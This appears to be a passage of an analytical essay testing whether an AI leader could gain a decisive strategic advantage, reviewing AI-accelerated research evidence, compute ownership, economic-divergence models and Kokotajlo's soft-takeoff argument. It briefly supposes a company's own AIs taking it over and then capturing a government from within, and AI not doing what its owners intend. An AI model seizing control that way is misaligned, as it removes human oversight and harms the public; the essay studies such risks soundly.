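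AI may also be good at improving only part of the system. Suppose training requires two processes, and the total computation is the sum of what each uses. If AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one and leaves the other unchanged, the total falls quickly and then levels off. If the two used equal amounts at the start, the total can never drop below half its original level. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". It is another example of Amdahl's law, and it means that a period of rapid acceleration is weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

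### Evidence from software developers

Researchers can best observe AI speeding up work in software, because programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what the two did afterwards.

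The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who used all three made 180 percent more commits, which are recorded batches of code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, which are versions of the software for others to use.

The contrast between 180 and 30 is slightly unfair because the first figure includes agents that work alone, which cannot release software. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers therefore calculated no effect on releases for these agents. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent, so most of the gain still did not carry through to releases.

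Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps that follow coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. If it is below 1 and human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI-written code would raise final output by only a finite amount.

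They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which would include much of the code that AI laboratories use for research.

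*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) they completed. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

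The company roughly met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but other things also changed during that time. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a factor of 1.46 at April 2026's level of AI use. Using two stricter methods, they estimated average effects since adoption of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. They think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

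The changes in the company's code review are more relevant to premise 1 than the exact size of the gain. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 89 percent of pull requests before the change and 68 percent after it, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The company ran into a human bottleneck and partly removed it by giving the work to AI, which raised *p* in Amdahl's formula. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, although that measure misses many kinds of defect.

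The speed-up also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by about 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers consider the company unusually favourable for AI because it didn't limit how much its developers could use the tools, so other firms would probably gain less.

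### Evidence from inside an AI laboratory

AI laboratories report more dramatic figures, but most do not measure the speed of research. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it ignores quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using its model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

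Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster, which is the figure most likely to mislead readers. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times faster.

The figure of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, so it can't be used as *s* in Amdahl's formula to work out how much faster AI research now goes. *s* is the time a person needs to do the job divided by the time Claude needs to do it equally well, and the result includes neither time. Faster training code could speed up research indirectly by shortening experiments, but only if the same improvements worked on the code that laboratories use for their largest models, which engineers have already spent years optimising.

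Some evidence suggests that heavily optimised code is much harder to improve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimate that each further 1 percent now takes people about 16 hours of work. They gave six AI models the already optimised code from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000, but The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that many observers think the agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit.

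In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, which means AI at least did large parts of it under close human direction, but none was at AL5.

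To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and another assigned the levels, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Because Anthropic used Claude to grade how much Claude does, the exact figure is open to some doubt. But grading errors seem unlikely to explain all of a rise as large as this one, from under 1 to 26 percent in six months.

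The index still does not measure speed. If AI had eliminated 26 percent of the working time and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. That estimate could be too low, because AI also speeds up much of the work it does not lead. It could also be too high, because supervision takes time and 26 percent of the work may have taken less than 26 percent of the hours.

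Anthropic's safety assessments are a useful check on these figures because they directly evaluate whether AI is transforming the pace of research. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. A few months earlier, staff had estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. The estimate and the assessment could both be right if writing code and running experiments were only part of what limited AI progress.

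### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these measurements to estimate whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Under their condition, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*; the amount by which a more capable AI increases research effort; and the amount by which better algorithms increase AI capability.

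They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. On that scale, the value relating better algorithms to capability is about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

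The productivity gain per point appears to be lower than 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. One randomised trial from that period found that AI made experienced developers 19 percent slower. If AI has since quadrupled productivity, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required roughly a tenfold increase in productivity.

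A different estimate of algorithmic progress could change this result. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times more efficient each year instead of three. Using it in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent gain per point would be enough. On the other hand, technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If productivity has only doubled, the gain per point is about 4 percent, which is below both thresholds.

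The gain per point also seems to be rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips are scarce, so the company probably would not have done this unless the tools helped. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors discuss data, computing and experiments as possible bottlenecks. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

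### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is most credible for tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as optimising a program, finding software bugs or proving theorems. An AI can make thousands of attempts at these tasks and discard the failures without waiting for anyone. If self-sustaining acceleration comes soon, Cunningham and colleagues expect it to appear in these tasks first, with much slower progress in messier fields.

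The premise is weakest for tasks that consist mostly of waiting for something, such as a long training run, a clinical trial, a new power station or a regulator's decision. A leading AI might plan these tasks better and avoid some failed attempts, but a rival whose AI thinks a tenth as fast could finish only slightly later. "Every relevant task" is therefore too broad, at least if the relevant tasks include building the chips and power supplies that AI research needs.

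AI research falls between these extremes. Much of it is programming, which AI already speeds up considerably, but some of it involves large experiments and decisions about which ideas to pursue. Whether a lead in such research grows depends on *r* and on how much algorithmic progress can make up for a lack of chips. Nobody has measured either well enough to say whether the lead would grow.

This evidence also doesn't directly address Premise 1, which is about the best AI and the second best. Demirer and He compared developers who used AI with developers who did not, and Anthropic's figures compare the company with its own past. If the two best AIs each do most of the programming at their laboratories, the difference between them could be far smaller than the difference between either one and an unaided human. The company that He and colleagues studied got its gains from commercial tools that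 its competitors could also buy.

A defender could drop the word "every" and claim only that the leader would be faster at building better AI overall. This is more plausible, but it makes the lead depend less on how fast the AI thinks and more on how many experiments the laboratory can run at once. A rival with a slower AI and five times as many chips could test five ideas in the 30 days that the leader spends testing one.

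## Does a lead turn into control of resources?

Premise 2 is that a faster AI gives its owner control of the resources AI development requires: chips and the energy to run them, capital, data, skilled people, and eventually robots and factories. The owner could earn money and buy these resources, or a friendly government could seize them or forbid their sale to anyone else. Researchers have measured computing power much more closely than the other resources, and so far no single developer comes close to controlling it.

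### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the largest developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice.

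| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The median estimate for OpenAI is about 10 percent higher than for Google DeepMind, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, assuming chips start running about three months after they are sold. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of that, and the five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller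 developers, AI for fields such as biology and robotics, and systems that select posts and ads on social media.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud providers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

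Location matters too, because a government can regulate or seize what is on its territory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The 5 percent figure for Chinese ownership leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, slightly more than SpaceXAI's entire supply.

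### A large share and the power to deny

These figures do not show whether anyone can keep computing power from a rival, and both Google and xAI have chosen to rent theirs to one, Anthropic. Google owns more than any other company, but about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI also notes that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

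A company can also deny chips to others without owning many itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If TSMC stopped work, every developer in the table would soon run short of chips, including the one with the best AI.

The clearest case today of denying resources to rivals is the United States government's restriction of advanced chip exports to China, whose share of the world's AI computing power has fallen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But these controls don't restrain an American laboratory's domestic competitors, and smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power.

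Buying up chips would not deny them to rivals for long unless the buyer also controlled production. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If that continued, someone who owned every AI chip today and bought no more would own a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. No laboratory could come close to affording all the new chips as well. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, while Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at about $45 billion a year in May 2026.

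Some evidence nevertheless suggests that better AI brings in more resources. In the first three months of 2026, as demand surged for AI that can write code and carry out tasks, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. In April, the company signed large new contracts for computing power with Amazon and Google. In an illustration from Epoch, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power. Their combined computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

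That would be an extraordinary concentration, but it would be split between two competing companies, and neither could exclude the other merely by growing. Their growth would also slow once they held most of the chips, because they could then expand only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

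### Growing faster than everyone else

If growth did accelerate, a leader might not need to take resources from anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the previous section's paper on software improvement, asks whether the country that leads in AI could become so rich that the rest of the world hardly mattered. He treats this as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

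A lead cannot turn into control of resources if everyone grows exponentially at the same rate. Suppose the leader's economy has size 1 and the follower's 0.9. If both grow by 3 percent a year, both are about 19 times larger after a century, and the ratio is still 1 to 0.9.

Davidson argues that advanced AI would change the type of growth. At present, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AI and robots able to do all kinds of work, it could, and those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy grew. (He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to cause a significant acceleration.)

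The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. If *Y* is output, *t* is time and *a* is a constant, then

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*²

and an economy that starts at *Y*₀ follows the path

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *aY*₀*t*)

With *a* = 0.03, the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year and the follower at 2.7 percent. The table shows what happens if the two economies do not trade or copy each other's technology.

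| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 30 years | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 33 years (*t* = 0.99/*a*) | 100 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

The leader's share of combined output seems to change little for two decades, but by year 33 it has risen from 53 percent to 92 percent. The follower's economy has also grown ninefold by then. It passed the leader's original size in the fourth year, and it reaches every later size about 3.7 years after the leader did. If the leader built its first dominant system early in this period, the follower may well have the means to build a better one by year 33. The growth argument therefore supports the claim that the leader would dominate much more than the claim that nothing more powerful could be built.

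Taken literally, the formula makes the leader's output infinite a few months after year 33. In reality, growth would run into limits. Davidson points out that a leader who reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and the others would then catch up. He thinks the leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep that share even after everyone had the same technology.

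He is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 60 percent of the available resources. Even in the lopsided case, the other countries would be left with a tenth of the sun's output, about 100 million times the energy that now reaches the Earth. They would be hopelessly outmatched, but would still have enough energy to run a better AI than any that exists today.

### The need for more than half the world economy

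The table assumes that the economies don't trade, and Forethought's essay treats this as a serious objection. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before the argument works in its favour.

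Davidson thinks the leader in AI might turn its lead into control of resources. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. (Its share can't literally rise eightfold from 25 percent, but if its output rose from one third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

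However, no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on firms in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. This assumes that ending trade hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader starts with 55 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the others lose only one third of theirs. The leader's output falls to about 18 percent of the original world total and the others' to 30 percent, so the others are on course to outgrow the leader. Davidson suggests that the leader might instead reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to end trade in order to negotiate a favourable deal.

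A majority bloc might also hesitate to leave the minority behind because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. This worry is strongest for loose coalitions. A national government can stop its own regions from splitting off, and a shared ideology might hold an alliance together.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology, mainly because of where physical resources are. An AI may be able to design better robots, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad, for instance by having AI teach German workers to build the new robots in German factories. Those robots, and the factories that made the next generation, would then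 be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

One commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong sees leaks as less of an obstacle. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, few people will know anything worth leaking, so even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Other countries would therefore still have considerable power over the outcome.

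Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could also do this. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's computing power, and then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else before it lost the monopoly. He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its number of machines every month, reaching $512 trillion.

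He had estimated that soon after human-level AI arrives, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, he judged the scenario more plausible than this estimate implies, because by then AI might have improved its own software far beyond human level. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening while it grew.

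### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, offers a more detailed model, in which rivals catch up through copying and hardware can run short. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead. The gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. Even a small lead can therefore qualify if it keeps growing.

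The model follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap *x* is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap *z* is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap *h* is the difference in how much equipment they have to run it on. All three are in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means a twofold lead, and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Each year they change as follows:

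change in *x* = φ + λx·*x* + β·(the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = ξ + ρ·*x* + λz·*z* − τ·(any excess of *z* over *h*)

change in *h* = ψ + μ·*y* + λh·*h*

Here *y* is the income gap, which depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the follower catches up. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, the kind of feedback associated with an intelligence explosion.

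The other letters represent how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can support, the shortage slows deployment (τ), but income from AI can pay for more hardware (μ).

When hardware is plentiful, the third equation has no effect on the first two. Suppose λx and λz are both negative, so the technology and deployment gaps would each close if left alone. A technology gap of *x* pushes the deployment gap up until it reaches ρ*x* / |λz|, where catching up cancels the push. That much extra deployment adds βρ*x* / |λz| to the technology gap every year, while catching up removes |λx|*x*. The technology gap therefore grows when

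βρ > λx·λz

The gaps also grow if λx + λz is positive. In Sytsma's simulations, λz is always negative, so the sum can be positive only when λx is positive. A positive λx makes the right-hand side of the inequality negative, so the condition above is met automatically.

### Three cases worked through

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and rivals catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", rivals also catch up quickly and AI does not improve itself, but the leader learns a great deal from wide use. The "stable gap" lies between the two.

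| Case | λx and λz (each) | β | ρ | βρ | λx·λz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 |

As expected, the gaps close in the scaling wall and widen in the flywheel. The flywheel's logarithmic gaps double about once a year, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year, sixteenfold after two and 256-fold after three.

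The stable gap also fails the test, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225, and yet Sytsma presents it as a case in which the lead stays within bounds. The explanation is that hardware runs short. The leader can then learn only from the AI it has the equipment to run, and if investment responds quickly, the condition for widening gaps becomes

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

For the stable gap, where μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gaps close. But they close slowly, eventually halving about once every 30 years, so they look almost permanent on a 20-year chart.

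In the flywheel, the follower falls further behind even when hardware is scarce. With μ at 0.1 and λh at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The shortage slows the leader, so that its logarithmic lead doubles every four or five years instead of every year, but the leader still pulls away by spending its extra income on equipment. Sytsma describes hardware in this situation as a moat, because the follower is too poor to buy what it would need to catch up. This is the part of the model closest to premise 2, and it requires no intelligence explosion.

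### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the gaps tended to close. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, reaching that ratio in 20 years would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

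The lowest of these figures comes from a three-month head start with slow investment, and the highest from a two-year head start with fast investment. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the gaps closed.

The remaining runs counted as decisive economic advantages because their gaps tended to widen. Yet by year 20, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. That is hardly decisive in the ordinary sense, though the gap might become so later.

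Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, and these took about ten years on average. The remaining 4 percent took longer, and nearly all of them depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two came from the flywheel with plentiful hardware, because a leader that deploys AI rapidly soon runs short of equipment.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. The more effective policy was "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. In its strong form, it prevented 92.8 percent of hundredfold gaps when λx was negative, but only 11.5 percent when λx was positive. Limiting where the leader could sell and deploy its AI prevented 19.3 percent and 0.8 percent, respectively.

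### How much the results depend on the ranges

These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the values of λx that Sytsma chose to explore. Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, which is 62.5 percent positive, so about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λx. Only 82 of those, or about 5 percent, reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx. The first figure applies if rivals always catch up faster than the leader's AI can improve itself, and the second applies if the opposite is true. The overall share of roughly half combines the two in proportions set by the chosen range.

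The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research and supposes that automation makes the leader's software improve four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after rivals copy what they can. Multiplying these gives about 0.53 a year. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the gain, the limit would be about 0.1.

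The model also uses this number in a way that probably makes runs with a high λx too explosive. In the calculation, a faster research programme adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap each year, whatever the size of the gap. The model multiplies λx by the gap, so the same programme adds more each year as the lead grows. The two agree when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, but when it is 100 times ahead, the gap widens more than four times as fast in the model as the calculation implies.

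The results on denial also depend on how large the policy's effect is. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from λx, which would turn only 12 percent of the positive values in the range negative. The medium and weak versions subtract 0.04 and 0.02, which would turn 8 and 4 percent negative, and they averted 6.2 and 3.0 percent of hundredfold gaps. The success rates follow these shares so closely that they seem to reflect mainly how much denial Sytsma assumed was possible. A policy that could subtract 0.3 would probably look far more effective. The 92.8 percent success rate against a negative λx is based on only about 80 runs.

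His finding about timing is less sensitive to these choices. When a gap is self-reinforcing, the same intervention achieves more while the gap is small, as the simulations show. But the follower would have to act before it was clear whether the lead would grow or fade.

### What the model leaves out

Several of the simplifications Sytsma acknowledges in the model make divergence more likely. The parameters never change during a run, so a follower 50 times poorer than the leader catches up at the same proportional rate as one that is nearly level. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, because there was more to copy, gaps that widen without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size. The model also has no explicit trade in goods between the blocs, although trade could decide who gets the robots if Davidson is right.

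In the main version of the model, AI can replace human workers in every task. In a more general version, people can remain useful, and deploying AI has less effect while it still does only a small part of the work. A decisive advantage remains possible, but the timing would probably change. The model also treats chips, data centres and electricity as a single quantity, although a bloc might have plenty of one and be short of another. Finally, it assumes that the AI does what its owners intend. If it did not, the winning bloc might not control its wealth.

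Even a hundredfold gap in income would not by itself exclude the follower. Sytsma stresses that calling an economic advantage decisive does not imply that the leader can coerce the follower, and that a follower that fails to close the gap may still be capable in absolute terms.

The leader would, however, have the means to try to deny the follower resources. If each bloc invested a tenth of its income in hardware, a leader 100 times richer would spend ten times the follower's entire annual income on hardware each year. It could outbid the follower for every chip on the open market. A follower with its own chip factories would not have to bid, so the leader would need some other way to stop it, such as cutting off the machines and materials those factories depend on.

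## How rivals can copy, combine, sabotage and deter

Even if a leader had the best AI and the most money, its rivals could copy its work, pool their own, disrupt its projects, or threaten it with weapons it cannot stop. Premise 3 assumes that the leader could overcome all of these responses from every rival at once.

### The case for dominance without a sudden leap

People who doubt that one AI will dominate often expect progress to be gradual and spread across many projects. Paul Christiano has said that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and during the Industrial Revolution several leading countries kept one another in check. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's description for the sake of argument but still sees a 30 percent or higher chance that one AI project, or one AI, will be able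 to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks a project with that ability might choose not to use it.

Kokotajlo starts by comparing countries across time using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world in 1910. He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition.

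Thirty years of progress would take three years at ten times the speed, and 0.3 years (just under four months) at a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo infers that at those speeds, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be as decisive as a 30-year lead would have been in the industrial era.

He says he is no historian. The comparison overstates the leader's advantage, because the imagined Germany arrives in 1910 with its factories, fuel and trained soldiers, while an AI laboratory three years ahead in software might be in a country whose factories were no better than anyone else's. New types of warship also made their owners' existing fleets obsolete, and other countries with good shipyards could build the new types too.

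### Pulling ahead by keeping secrets

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show that a project would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to dominate its rivals. This answers the common objection that no single project could innovate that fast. In the model, each project chooses which of its innovations to publish. It can use all of its own innovations and any that others have published.

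Suppose a leader makes 12 innovations a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and each publishes half of its own. The leader has its own 12 plus five from each rival, for a total of 57. Each rival has its own 10, five from each of the other eight, and six from the leader, for a total of 56. The leader pulls ahead of each rival even though the rivals together make 90 innovations to its 12.

But it does so very slowly. The table shows how long a rival would need to catch up with the leader's current position after ten years, if they started level and no two projects ever made the same innovation.

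| Who publishes | Leader's yearly gain | Each rival's yearly gain | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes half | 57 | 56 | 9 weeks |
| Rivals publish half, the leader nothing | 57 | 50 | 1.4 years |
| Nobody publishes | 12 | 10 | 2 years |

The leader here gains far more from secrecy than from its slightly better research. Kokotajlo also expects the gap to compound, because a project with more innovations to draw on should innovate faster.

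The leader would have to keep its secrets for several years. Kokotajlo argues that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research, since AI projects would still be human institutions. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also doubts that a leader would have to sell its innovations to survive, because investors and parent companies already fund AI laboratories through years of losses. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project.

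In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and stop sharing their work. The front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range looks like a slip, because at ten to a hundred times the old pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

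### Where the argument went wrong

Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the argument contained a big mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

He compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only a little, and the gap in time becomes much smaller.

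Suppose the leader in the model is 56 ideas ahead, which is one year's gain for a rival, and then everyone starts to innovate ten times faster. Each rival now gains 560 ideas a year, so it could make up those 56 ideas in about five weeks. The leader gains 570 a year, which adds only ten ideas a year to its lead, less than a week's gain for a rival. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the leader would need to have hoarded 1,680 ideas.

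Kokotajlo concludes that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes, which is nearly the opposite of what he had argued. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and that such leads are fairly common. He also thinks a single corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when progress began to speed up, compared with about 12 percent for the leader in the model.

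Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the United States government from within, without having to defeat it in a war. The company would use lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, and its own AIs would probably have taken over the company first. He reports that Christiano agrees a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but does not expect a company to do so.

One reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe", and admitted that his model was rough. If the reader is right, a fixed lead in time can still become decisive, because it amounts to a larger lead in ideas as progress accelerates, provided that most of the leader's progress is its own.

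### How long leads last today

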